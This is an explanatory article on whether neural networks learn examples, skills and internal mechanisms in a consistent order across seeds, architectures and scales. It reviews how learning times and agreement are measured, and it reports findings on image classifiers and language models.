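# Do neural networks learn things in the same order? Consistency across random seeds, architectures and scales

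## What it means for networks to learn in the same order

The learning order of a neural network is the sequence in which it learns examples, skills or internal structures during training. A language model, for instance, can usually copy a word from its input well before it can translate one. Researchers have found evidence that this order is much the same across networks, even when they start from different random numbers, follow different designs or differ greatly in size. *Let's Agree to Agree* (Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, 2020) was an early demonstration in image classifiers. It is still debatable how much of this agreement is due to the networks themselves and how much is due to the data.

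### How a network trains

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The architecture specifies how those weights combine with an input to produce an output, including how many layers there are, how wide each one is, and what passes between them. An image classifier takes in pixels and outputs a probability for each possible label. A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

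Before training, a network's weights are random and its outputs are useless. Gradient descent improves the weights a little at a time. The training program runs a small batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, the average prediction error. For a language model, the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the token that came next. The program then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a short way in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, the weights *w* become *w* − η∇L(*w*), where ∇L is the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight) and η, the learning rate, scales the move. Each update is called a step and uses a new batch, and one full pass through the training data is an epoch. Image classifiers usually train for many epochs. Large language models often go through most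 of their text only once, so people count their progress in steps or tokens.

A finished network carries no readable record of what it learned first, so finding the order requires checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. The Pythia models, a family of openly published language models, are a common source. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports that training runs for 143,000 steps of about two million tokens each, with 154 checkpoints that are close together at the start (steps 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512) and 1,000 steps apart later. A researcher tests the checkpoints on each skill and notes its learning time, the point in training at which the skill counts as learned under a stated rule, such as the first checkpoint above 80% accuracy. Sorting the skills by learning time gives the learning order.

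### Why two runs of one recipe end with different weights

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) defines a training configuration, or recipe, as everything needed for training except the random seed. The seed is the number that determines a run's random elements, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data. In image training, it often also determines the random crops and flips applied to each image.

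Training runs with the same seed can still produce different weights. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) held the starting weights, the data order and the variations applied to the pictures constant. Repeated runs on ordinary processors had identical weights after 10,000 steps, but on graphics processors, where most training happens, tiny differences in the arithmetic made the weights diverge within 100 steps.

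Such tiny differences matter because training amplifies them. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of an image classifier at the start of training, changed a single weight in one, and trained both with the same sequence of random events. The copies ended up in separate low-loss regions, meaning that the loss rose along the straight line between their final weights. The same change had far less effect when made after 0.5% of training. So training is most sensitive at the very beginning, which is also when runs with different seeds differ most.

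Modern networks have many more weights than they need to fit their data, so many different settings of the weights reach a low loss, and training runs can end up at different ones. Some of these settings compute the same function, because swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of 100 neurons can be ordered in more than 10^157 ways. Kwok and colleagues tried to undo this reordering in their diverged copies, but the barrier between the copies didn't change. They think the copies had come to compute different functions, though they don't rule out that a better matching method would remove the barrier.

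Two runs can have very different weights and still make similar predictions, so comparing predictions is a more promising way to look for similarity than comparing weights. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) tracked the output probabilities of networks with different architectures and training methods, and found that their paths lay on the same low-dimensional surface inside an enormous space of possible predictions.

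### Four levels of the question

"Do networks learn in the same order?" is a different question depending on what one puts in order.

The smallest unit is a single training example, such as a photograph of a hamster. A network has learned the example when it labels it correctly and keeps doing so. Researchers ask whether the photographs that one run learns in its third epoch are also among those that another run learns early. They ask the same about test images, which the network never trained on.

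Over training, a language model's next-word probabilities follow different kinds of regularity, even where there is no right answer to master. Take "She poured a glass of red". Word frequency alone favours "the" as the next word. The word "red" might favour "light", and the longer run "glass of red" favours "wine". An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and an n-gram model predicts the last word from the n−1 words before it, so these three predictions come from models with n equal to 1, 2 and 4. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found that language models' predictions follow n-gram probabilities in order of increasing n during training.

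A whole skill is measured by averaging over many test items. The skill can be a rule of grammar, as in the 67 tests used in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021). It can also be a small task, like forming a plural or naming the capital of a country. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 91 such tasks for *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, some of them chains of simpler ones (translate a word, then reverse its letters).

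At the level of internal structures, learning order means the order in which mechanisms form inside the network. The best-known example is the induction head, a type of attention head. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same continuation will follow. If "Maria Ortega" appeared in the first paragraph and the text has just reached "Maria" again, the head raises the probability of "Ortega". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that in models Olsson and colleagues examined in 2022, these heads formed within a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training.

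Agreement at one level doesn't guarantee agreement at another. Two language models may both learn plurals before translation but learn the individual plurals in unrelated orders, and their internals may be quite different. Choshen and colleagues explicitly allow for this. They call two models similar if their scores rank the grammar tests in a similar order, even if everything inside the models differs.

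### Five separate claims

Much of the confusion comes from conflating five claims: that networks learn skills in the same order, learn them at the same time, reach the same final ability, give the same answers on individual items, and progress along a single dimension. The invented example below, with three runs and three skills, helps distinguish them. A skill counts as learned when accuracy first reaches 60%.

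| | Copying a word | Forming a plural | Translating a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | step 1,000; ends at 99% | step 4,000; ends at 96% | step 9,000; ends at 91% |
| Run B | step 3,000; ends at 97% | step 10,000; ends at 88% | step 40,000; ends at 63% |
| Run C | step 1,000; ends at 99% | step 9,000; ends at 96% | step 4,000; ends at 91% |

Runs A and B both learn copying first, then plurals, then translation, so they have the *same order*. Their *timing* differs, and not by a constant factor: run B takes 3 times as long as run A to learn copying, 2.5 times as long for plurals and more than 4 times as long for translation. Their *final ability* also differs, since run B barely learns translation. Run C ends with exactly the same final ability as run A but learns the skills in a different order.

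Real networks can follow similar paths at different speeds. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks* found that a larger network follows a path similar to that of a smaller one of similar design, but gets further along it in the same number of steps. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), the machinery of induction heads reached its final size at 20 to 23 billion tokens in two models and at about 6 billion in models trained on a different text collection. Part of the difficulty is choosing how to measure training progress, because two runs may learn something at different steps but at the same loss. Choshen and colleagues found that architectures learn at different paces, so they compared two model sizes at equal perplexity (the exponential of the loss) instead of at equal steps.

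Giving the *same answers on individual items* is a much stricter criterion than getting the same score. Suppose two runs both form plurals with 88% accuracy on a list of 100 words. Each gets 12 words wrong, but not necessarily the same 12. If their errors don't overlap, the runs disagree on 24 words. In actual networks, the errors partly overlap. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained one image classifier repeatedly to an accuracy of about 91.7%, and found that any two runs gave different labels to about 8% of the test images, a little under half the maximum possible at that accuracy. Jordan ran one recipe 60,000 times and found that the runs were, for practical purposes, equally good, since those that scored well on one half of the test images were hardly better than average on the other half. Yet only 36.2% of those runs got one particular image right. Language models behave similarly. van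 der Wal and colleagues measured how often runs with different seeds chose the same answers on multiple-choice questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was about 0.5 for most of training, although average accuracy hardly varied between seeds.

*One-dimensional progress* is the most ambitious of the five claims. Choshen and colleagues propose it for grammar, where a model's overall performance would predict which grammatical rules it has already acquired. To illustrate how this could fail, they describe two models that differ only in their nouns. One produces only feminine nouns and the other only plural ones, so the models have the same average performance but different skills.

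Networks can learn skills in the same order even if their average performance doesn't determine their score on each skill. For example, one run might currently score 90% on copying, 30% on plurals and 0% on translation, while another scores 65%, 55% and 0%. Both average 40%, despite their different scores. Both have so far passed the 60% mark only on copying, and both may go on to learn plurals and then translation. Conversely, if average performance does determine the score on every skill, and the average rises steadily, then every network passes the marks in the same order for as far as it gets.

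### Why agreement is surprising, and why it may be trivial

Networks can learn three skills in six orders, so two unrelated runs would agree one time in six. They can learn ten skills in more than 3.6 million orders, so researchers don't expect an exact match. They instead report a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two orderings agree. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee a high correlation. Runs start from unrelated weights and see examples in random order, and a small change to one weight can lead to a different solution. Hacohen and colleagues constructed artificial datasets that networks learned successfully but in no common order.

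Networks may learn things in the same order only because some things are more frequent or easier than others. If a text collection repeats names in every paragraph but pairs a French word with its English equivalent once in a thousand pages, it would be odd for any learner to pick up the translation first. Frequency may also explain the n-gram stages, since short runs of words recur more often than long ones and provide more examples to learn from.

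Differences in difficulty between images can also inflate measures of agreement. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, compared eleven very different image classifiers on a standard test set. Nearly all of them got the same 46.0% of the images right and the same 11.5% wrong. Without those images, the agreement between models dropped sharply, in many cases to almost nothing. Their result concerns final answers, but the same concern applies to learning order, where a high correlation can come from very coarse agreement. Suppose two runs agree only on which images are easy (46.0%), intermediate (42.5%) and hopeless (11.5%), and each orders the images at random within those groups. The rank correlation between their orderings would still be about 0.82 (one minus the sum of the cubes of the three shares).

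Frequency and ease probably explain much of the order, but not all of it. If the data alone fixed the order, other kinds of learner would follow it too. Hacohen and colleagues tested AdaBoost, an older method that combines many simple classifiers, and found that the order in which it learned a set of images correlated only weakly with that of the networks. Choshen and colleagues got a similar result for grammar with n-gram models, which did not come to resemble the neural models even at equal average performance. Ease is also hard to define. Hacohen and colleagues found that the same example can be easy in one dataset and hard in another, so ease depends on the dataset as well as the image, and defining it as whatever networks learn early would be circular. Even if the order came entirely from word frequency, a small model could still be used to forecast what a large one will learn next.

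The evidence comes in several kinds, partly because training large networks repeatedly is expensive. *Pythia* (2023) estimated the cost of training its models with 25 seeds at about 10 million dollars. Researchers therefore train small networks many times, but for larger ones they mostly compare the published checkpoints of single runs. Other researchers look for internal structures or study networks that learn by trial and error. Experiments that break the shared order, and mathematical models simple enough to solve, offer evidence about where that order comes from.

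## How learning times and shared order are measured

To compare the order in which two networks learn, a researcher needs a rule for when a network has learned something and a measure of how closely the two orders agree. Researchers use several of each, and the choice can change the result. For the same pair of models, one rule can give perfect agreement and another a negative correlation.

### When a network has learned an image

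The obvious rule is to take the first moment at which the network labels the image correctly. But an untrained network choosing among ten labels gets about one image in ten right by luck, so many images would count as learned before the network had learned anything. Hacohen and colleagues instead use the last epoch after which the network always gets the image right. If ŷₜ(*x*) is the network's label for image *x* after epoch *t*, and *y* is the correct label, the learning time is

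τ(*x*) = the smallest *t* for which ŷₛ(*x*) = *y* at every epoch *s* ≥ *t*.

Under this rule, one late mistake can move the learning time by many epochs. Suppose a network learns an image at epoch 5 of 100 and then gets it right 99% of the time, with each mistake independent of the others. It has about a 60% chance of making at least one mistake in the remaining 95 epochs, and a mistake is as likely at epoch 90 as at epoch 10. An image that the network gets wrong at the end of training has no learning time under this rule.

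*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) measures learning time using the network's own final label instead of the correct one. If a network ends up labelling a certain cat a dog, the learning time for that image is the step at which the label settled on "dog". Every image therefore has a learning time, but that time marks when the label stopped changing, and the label may be wrong. Because networks train at different speeds, the paper also rescales the times so that 0 is the start of training and 1 is the point by which the labels of 95% of the images have settled.

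How often a network forgets an example can be a measure of that example's difficulty. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) track whether the network labels each image correctly during training. A learning event is a change from incorrect to correct between consecutive steps, and a forgetting event is a change from correct to incorrect. The more forgetting events an image has, the harder it is, and an image that the network never learns counts as forgotten infinitely often. Checking every image after every update would take too much computation, so they check an image only when it comes up in a training batch. Their count is therefore a lower bound, since it misses any forgetting between checks. As a control, they also applied updates made by shuffling the real gradients. These updates caused at most two forgetting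 events per image, and usually less than one.

The number of times a network forgets an image doesn't measure when the network learned it. A network could learn one image in epoch 2 and then forget it ten times, or learn another in epoch 80 and never forget it. Toneva and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.56 between the number of forgetting events and how late the network first got the image right.

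The accessibility score pools many networks, so that slips by single networks matter less. For each image and each epoch *e*, Hacohen and colleagues compute the share of *N* separately trained networks that are correct:

TPaₑ(*x*) = (number of networks that label *x* correctly after *e* epochs) / *N*.

The true-positive agreement for an image is the share of networks that classify it correctly at a given epoch. Its average over epochs is the accessibility score, which is high for images that most networks learn early. The score doesn't separate how early networks learn an image from how many of them learn it. It is 0.5 for an image that every network learns exactly halfway through training, and also for an image that half the networks get right from the start and the other half never learn. Because the score is calculated across a collection of networks, it also doesn't show the order in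 which any one of them learned the images.

Prediction depth needs no checkpoints at all. Baldock and colleagues take a finished network and record its internal description of an image (a list of numbers) after each layer. At each layer they find the 30 training images with the most similar descriptions and let them vote on the label. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which the vote always matches the network's final answer:

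depth(*x*) = the smallest *l* for which the vote after every layer *m* ≥ *l* equals the network's final label.

Prediction depth uses layers where the formula for τ uses epochs. The paper reports that, on average, the network settles earlier in training on images with a small prediction depth, in all the datasets and architectures it covers. This relationship can fail for individual images, and an image's depth can change a lot depending on whether the network trained on it. For example, if the network has never seen a particular picture of a bird against a blue sky, the vote may be "aeroplane" from the early layers on. If the picture was in the training data with the label "bird", the vote may reach that label only in the late layers.

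### When a language model has learned a word or a skill

A language model gives each word a probability, so there is no single moment at which it gets a word right. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, work with surprisal, −log₂ *P*(*w*), which rises by one bit each time the probability of word *w* halves. They took 611 words from a standard checklist of children's vocabulary and computed each word's average surprisal over up to 512 occurrences, at about 200 points in training. They then fitted an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to each word's results. A word counts as learned when its curve crosses

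(surprisal of random guessing + lowest surprisal the model reaches for that word) / 2.

The halfway mark comes from research on children, which dates a word to the age at which half of them say it.

Each word has its own surprisal threshold, so even a word that the model never predicts well gets a learning time, which may be early. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, random guessing gives a surprisal of 15 bits. A word that ends training at 5 bits counts as learned when its surprisal falls to 10 bits, a probability of 1 in 1,024. A word that ends at 11 bits counts as learned at 13 bits, a probability of only 1 in 8,192.

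The assumed shape of the curve can also mislead. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) reports that a word's surprisal tends to level off near the value predicted by its overall frequency before falling again. A single S-curve fits this path badly, so the paper uses a curve with two S-shaped parts. The plateau also affects what "learned" means. If the word that ends at 5 bits makes up one token in 1,024, knowing its frequency is enough to bring its surprisal down to 10 bits, so it would count as learned when the model knew how common it was but not where to expect it.

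For skills, Liu and colleagues use thresholds instead of fitted curves because many of their accuracy curves are irregular. With an absolute threshold θ, a skill's learning time is the first checkpoint at which accuracy exceeds θ. With a relative threshold α, it is the first checkpoint at which accuracy reaches α times the model's best accuracy on that skill during training. Chang and Bergen's halfway mark is also a relative threshold, but it uses surprisal and is measured from the level of random guessing.

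### One pair of models under two thresholds

This invented example illustrates how much the threshold matters. A researcher tests six checkpoints of a large model and six of a small model on skills A to D.

| Model and skill | Accuracy at checkpoints 1 to 6 | First checkpoint above 0.5 | First checkpoint at half its own maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, A | .2, .9, .95, .95, .95, .95 | 2 | 2 |
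| Large, B | .1, .3, .7, .9, .9, .9 | 3 | 3 |
| Large, C | 0, .1, .3, .6, .8, .9 | 4 | 4 |
| Large, D | 0, 0, .1, .3, .6, .8 | 5 | 5 |
| Small, A | .1, .3, .6, .8, .9, .9 | 3 | 3 |
| Small, B | 0, .1, .3, .55, .7, .8 | 4 | 4 |
| Small, C | 0, .1, .1, .3, .45, .55 | 6 | 4 |
| Small, D | 0, .06, .08, .08, .1, .1 | never | 2 |

With an absolute threshold of 0.5, both models learn A, then B, then C. D ranks last in both, in the small model because it never learns D. The two orders are identical, so Spearman's rank correlation, ρ (rho), is 1.

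With a relative threshold of one half, the large model's order stays the same, but D becomes the small model's first skill. The small model's accuracy on D peaks at 10%, so its threshold is 5%, which it passes at checkpoint 2 with 6% accuracy. The small model's ranks for A, B, C and D are now 2, 3.5, 3.5 and 1, with B and C tied. The large model's ranks are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so ρ is about −0.32. Without D, ρ would be about 0.87, so nearly all of the disagreement comes from a skill that the small model can't perform.

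Liu and colleagues suggest this explanation for their finding that published models agree much more closely under absolute thresholds than under relative ones. They add that passing an absolute threshold, set above chance, plausibly marks when the model has a working mechanism for the task.

But absolute thresholds also mix learning order with final ability. The small model passes 0.5 on C only at checkpoint 6, partly because its accuracy levels off so low. With a threshold of 0.8, it never counts as having learned C, which then ties with D. The test can cause the same problem. If a translation test accepts only one of several good answers, a model that translates well might level off at 70% and never count as having learned to translate.

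### Rank correlation and the tasks that no model learns

Spearman's ρ replaces each learning time with its rank and then computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks. Without ties, this is equal to

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of skills and *d* is the difference between a skill's ranks in the two models. Tied skills share the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy, and the formula no longer holds exactly, but the correlation between the ranks still works.

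If many of the ties are at the bottom, ρ can be very high for two models that learn in unrelated orders. In a second invented example, two models face 100 tasks and both fail to learn the same 50. They learn the other 50 in unrelated orders. The unlearned tasks tie for ranks 51 to 100, so each gets rank 75.5, while the learned tasks have an average rank of 25.5. Multiplying each task's distance from the overall average rank (50.5) in one model by its distance in the other, then adding up the products, gives about 62,500. Almost all of this total comes from the gap between learned and unlearned tasks. ρ is this total divided by the total for identical orders, 72,912.5, which gives about 0.86 despite the unrelated orders among the learned tasks.

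These models share only a limit on their final ability. An ordinary significance test wouldn't reveal the problem, because randomly shuffling all 100 tasks would almost never give such a high ρ. A more suitable baseline shuffles only the tasks that the models learned and leaves the unlearned ones in last place. In this example it gives an average ρ of 0.86, the same value the researcher observed. Researchers can also compute ρ only for tasks that both models learned, which would give about 0 here, and report separately which tasks each model learned.

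Liu and colleagues rank all unlearned tasks as tied for last. For a run of a trillion tokens, they record these tasks' learning time as 1,001 billion tokens. They report that accuracy on tasks that involve reversing a word usually stayed at 0 throughout training, so some of the agreement they measured probably comes from models failing at the same tasks.

### Agreement at one moment of training

Other measures compare what networks can do at the same stage of training, without assigning learning times. Hacohen and colleagues plot how many images have each value of the true-positive agreement. If all the networks are right about the same images, every image has a share of 0 or 1, and the distribution has two peaks. Suppose instead that 27 networks, each with 50% accuracy, are right about unrelated sets of images. About 95% of the images would then have shares between 0.3 and 0.7, in a single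 hump around the average accuracy. The paper measures how closely a distribution resembles two peaks with the score

kurtosis − skewness² − 1,

where kurtosis describes how heavy a distribution's tails are and skewness how lopsided it is. The score is 0 when every value falls on one of two points, and 2 for a bell curve.

Two peaks at one epoch show that the networks classify the same images correctly at that epoch. To infer a shared order, we also need to know that networks seldom misclassify an image after learning it. Each network then keeps the images it has learned and adds new ones, so if the peaks persist, all the networks must be learning roughly the same images at each stage.

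Agreement on answers should be compared with the agreement expected by chance at the same accuracy, because accurate networks have to agree on many images. Two networks with 95% accuracy are both right about at least 90% of the images. Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021), in *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, derive this minimum for a stricter measure, the number of images that all networks get right divided by the number that at least one gets right. The share of images that all networks get right is at least 1 minus the sum of their error rates, or 0 if the error rates add up to 100% or more. For five networks, this minimum is 0 at 80% accuracy and 50% at 90%. If the networks' successes were independent, all five would be right about 33% of images at 80% accuracy (0.8⁵) and 59% at 90% (0.9⁵). An observed value of 60% would therefore be strong evidence of agreement beyond chance at 80% accuracy,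 but almost no evidence of it at 90%.

The independence baseline is easy to exceed, though, because it treats every image as equally hard. Networks would exceed it even if they agreed only on the easiest and hardest images, like the ones Meding and colleagues removed.

Cohen's kappa builds the correction for chance into the measure. For two models with accuracies *a* and *b*, it is

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*), with *pₑ* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

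Here *pₒ* is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, and *pₑ* is the share expected if their successes were unrelated. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

Kappa values from different stages of training aren't directly comparable. Pliushch and colleagues point out that kappa is misleadingly low when one outcome is much more common than the other. Two models that agree on 92% of items have a kappa of 0.84 if both are 50% accurate, but only about 0.16 if both are 95% accurate. Kappa can also be low when a strong model is compared with a weak one, even if both learn items in the same order and one has got further. If one model is 90% accurate, another is 50% accurate, and the stronger model gets right everything the weaker one does, they agree on 60% of items. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is only 0.2. Hacohen and colleagues avoid such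 mismatches when comparing architectures by choosing epochs at which the accuracies are within one percentage point of each other.

Choshen and colleagues compare whole sets of scores. A model's performance vector at time *t* is the list of its accuracies on their 67 grammar tests:

pv(*Lₜ*) = [acc(*Lₜ*, *p*) for each test *p*].

Their measure of similarity is the Pearson correlation between two such vectors. A high correlation means that the same tests are relatively hard for the models at that moment, but the models may have learned them in different orders. Runs A and C in the previous section's invented table learned their skills in different orders, yet their final performance vectors have a correlation of 1.

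Choshen and colleagues compute the correlation throughout training, which is better evidence than a comparison of finished models. But correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores. Accuracies of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 correlate perfectly with accuracies of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, but at a threshold of 0.65 the first model has learned nothing and the second has learned everything. Accuracy also matters for the baseline, because correlation depends on differences between test scores, and these grow and shrink as models improve. Near the start of training, all the scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and a very strong model might score close to 100% on most tests. A suitable control is therefore another kind of model with the same average accuracy, such as the n-gram models in the grammar study.

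### Sparse checkpoints, noisy scores and lost skills

No rule can order two skills that a model learns between the same two checkpoints. For one set of animal photographs, Hacohen and colleagues used networks trained for 0, 10, 30, 60, 90, 120 and 140 epochs. An image that every network learns at epoch 31 therefore gets the same accessibility score, apart from chance differences, as one that every network learns at epoch 59. Liu and colleagues sampled about 20 checkpoints per model and report that they were roughly 20 billion tokens apart. That spacing is too coarse to order anything learned as early as the induction heads described in the previous section, which formed before 5 billion tokens. Such ties can raise ρ if both models have them on the same skills and lower it if only one does. Because so much happens early in training, Chang and Bergen placed more of their 200 measurements there.

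Noise especially affects rules based on the first crossing of a threshold, because each checkpoint is another chance to cross it by luck. Three of the logic tests in Liu and colleagues' collection have only 12 items each, with answers such as "True". A model that guesses between two answers has about a 2% chance of getting at least 10 of 12 right, enough to pass an 80% threshold. If it guesses independently at each of 20 checkpoints, it has about a 32% chance of passing at least once.

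As a check, Liu and colleagues also required a skill to stay above the threshold for three consecutive checkpoints. In the guessing example, this would reduce the chance of a false crossing to about 1 in 8,000. But a skill that a model first masters at one of its last two checkpoints then counts as never learned, which can create more ties for last place. With the absolute threshold of 0.5 in the four-skill illustration, this would happen to the large model's D and the small model's C.

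Some skills also get worse again. Choshen and colleagues found grammar tests on which accuracy fell during training, perhaps because the model applied a rule too widely or because the test was biased. If a model learns a skill and later loses it for good, a first-crossing rule still counts the skill as learned, but a rule that requires lasting success does not.

How much forgetting a study finds depends on how it measures it. Hacohen and colleagues report that once most networks have learned an image, they rarely forget it. Yet Toneva and colleagues found that only 31.3% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, were learned and never forgotten in all five of their runs. For handwritten digits the figure was 91.7%. These findings are compatible because Toneva and colleagues checked individual runs each time an image came up, so they caught brief lapses. Such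 lapses hardly change the share of a large collection of networks that are right at a few widely spaced epochs. If a single run lapses many times on an image, its first correct answer and its last mistake may be far apart, so it helps to check whether the learning order looks similar when either one is used to define learning time.

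## Image classifiers trained many times over

Training one network repeatedly with different random seeds is the most direct way to find out how much its learning order depends on chance, and image classifiers are small enough to train many times. Hacohen and colleagues trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, 22 of AlexNet and 6 of DenseNet on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. All three are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, but AlexNet is much less accurate. Its first guess is wrong for 45% of images, compared with 27% for DenseNet and 24% for ResNet-50.

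### Agreement between seeds

Before training, about the same very small share of the ResNet-50s got each image right. Within a few epochs, the images split abruptly into a large group that all 27 networks got wrong and a small group that all 27 got right. As training continued, images moved from the first group to the second, with few in between at any time. The distribution of images by the share of networks that got them right therefore had two peaks, both for the training images and for images the networks had never trained on. For simulated classifiers with the same accuracy but unrelated successes, the distribution had a single peak at every epoch. The real networks also mostly agreed on which wrong label to give.

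To measure the agreement, the researchers computed each training image's accessibility score in two separate collections of 13 ResNet-50s each. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.99.

The two peaks also appeared with handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, faces, and a text task in which 100 networks tagged questions from the website Stack Overflow by programming language. On a small set of animal photographs, the peaks remained when the researchers varied the learning rate, activation function, batch size (from 1 to 2,500) and method of setting the starting weights.

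### Why single runs agree less than collections

Two individual networks may learn in quite different orders even when the correlation between collections is 0.99. Jordan compared the final labels that pairs of classifiers gave to the test images of CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. Two runs with different seeds disagreed on about 8.5% of the images after short training and 5.19% after 128 epochs. Using the same seed but multiplying one starting weight by 1.001 led to nearly as much disagreement, 5.14%.

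Jordan's 60,000 runs of a 64-epoch recipe help explain how such disagreement can coexist with a stable average. Besides the image that only 36.2% of the runs classified correctly, there was another that 60.7% classified correctly. The runs got both right 21.83% of the time, almost exactly the 21.97% expected if the two results were independent. Of the nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five deviated from independence by more than two percentage points. A run therefore behaves like tossing a biased coin for each image. The recipe and the image determine the bias, and the seed determines how each toss comes out. Two runs will differ on the 36.2% image about 46% of the time, but two collections of a thousand runs will have almost the same success rate on it.

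The same data show how much of the agreement between runs comes from some images being harder than others. If a recipe gets an image wrong with probability ε, the chance that exactly one of two runs gets it right is 2ε(1 − ε). Assuming that errors on different images are independent, Jordan's success rates predict a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points in test accuracy, which implies that 2ε(1 − ε) averages about 4.2% over the 10,000 test images. If every image were equally hard, the average accuracy of 94.42% would give 10.5%. Differences in difficulty therefore remove more than half of the disagreement expected for equally hard images, and luck accounts for the rest.

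Averaging over many networks hides this luck and raises correlations. Suppose each network's score for an image is a shared value plus independent noise. If the scores of single networks have a correlation of *r*, the average scores of two collections of *N* networks have a correlation of

*r_N* = *Nr* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

For forgetting counts, Toneva and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.892 between single seeds and 0.976 between two groups of five seeds, which matches this formula. For the ResNet-50s, a correlation of 0.99 between collections of 13 would correspond to about 0.88 between single networks. That is still high, but a correlation of only 0.5 between single networks would give 0.93 between the collections. The very stable order is thus a property of the training recipe, and any one network departs from it for some images.

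Seeds also affect timing, at least early on. When Jordan trained networks for only 4 epochs, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.56 percentage points, whereas independent errors would have produced only 0.22, so some runs were better overall. After 64 epochs, Jordan estimates that the runs' accuracy on unlimited new images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. Each duration was a complete training run with its own schedule, so the 4-epoch networks aren't snapshots of the 64-epoch ones. These results are what one would expect if runs progress at slightly different speeds and end up equally good, but they don't establish the order in which the runs learned things.

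### Agreement between architectures

Hacohen and colleagues also compared different architectures and found correlations of 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet and 0.87 between AlexNet and each of the other two. There were only six DenseNets, so noise alone might have limited their correlation with ResNet-50 to about 0.99, in which case any real difference between the two architectures is small. Noise can't explain the lower correlation between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, because there were more than 20 networks of each.

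Part of that gap may come from differences in final accuracy rather than learning order. AlexNet never learns many of the images that ResNet-50 learns late, so their AlexNet scores are all low, regardless of the order in which ResNet-50 learns them. Correlations were lower still on smaller datasets. Scores from the convolutional network VGG-19 and a stripped-down version of it had a correlation of 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.78 on CIFAR-100. A correlation of 0.78 means one architecture's scores account for only about 61% of the variation in the other's.

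Comparing the two architectures at equal accuracy avoids most of the problem of their different final abilities. The researchers combined the ResNet-50s' predictions for each validation image by vote, did the same for the AlexNets, and compared the results at epochs when the two votes were equally accurate. As accuracy rose, the number of images that both got right grew, while the number that only one got right stayed low and roughly constant. After AlexNet stopped improving at about 60%, ResNet-50 first learned the remaining images that AlexNet already got right, then images that neither had learned. Voting cancels much of the random variation between runs, so the images that a single ResNet-50 and a single AlexNet got right would overlap less.

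Pliushch and colleagues used a stricter measure and found that five copies of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 agreed clearly more than they would have if their successes had been independent. Agreement was similar across four architectures, from LeNet5, a small early design, to DenseNet.

Hacohen and colleagues also removed the nonlinear operations from a small convolutional network. Without them, a network can compute only weighted sums of pixel values, however many layers it has. They trained 100 copies of this linear network and 100 of the ordinary one on photographs of five kinds of small mammal. The linear networks reached 43% accuracy and the ordinary ones 56%. Both kinds first learned roughly the same images, and the ordinary networks later learned others that remained hard for the linear ones.

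The linear networks agreed with each other even more closely than the ordinary ones. Their worst two-peak score, where 0 is perfect, was 0.06, compared with 0.22 for the ordinary networks. This is not very surprising, because linear classifiers have much less freedom to reach different solutions. Jordan found that a regularised linear model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of less than 0.01 percentage points between runs. The overlap between linear and ordinary networks is more informative, since it suggests that the earliest images are mostly ones that a weighted sum of pixels can already classify. But this can't be the full explanation, because AdaBoost with linear classifiers learned images in a quite different order.

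### A shared path through the space of predictions

Labels are a coarse measure because a network can become much more confident about an image without changing its answer. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Jialin Mao and colleagues compared the networks' predicted probabilities instead. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations, which combined six network designs with different optimisation methods, batch sizes, forms of regularisation and seeds. The networks ranged from 0.3 million to 43.9 million weights. Saving each one about 70 times during training gave them 151,407 models to compare.

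Each model assigns ten probabilities to each of 50,000 training images. The ten must sum to 1, so a model is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. The distance between two models that assign probabilities *p* and *q* is

*d* = −(1/*N*) Σₙ ln Σ_c √(*pₙ*(*c*) *qₙ*(*c*)),

where *n* runs over the *N* images and *c* over the labels. The distance is 0 if the models assign identical probabilities.

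The researchers then looked for a low-dimensional map that preserved these distances. Three dimensions captured 76% of the distances' structure, by a measure similar to explained variance, and 50 captured 98%. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet with 792 models, three dimensions captured nearly 84%.

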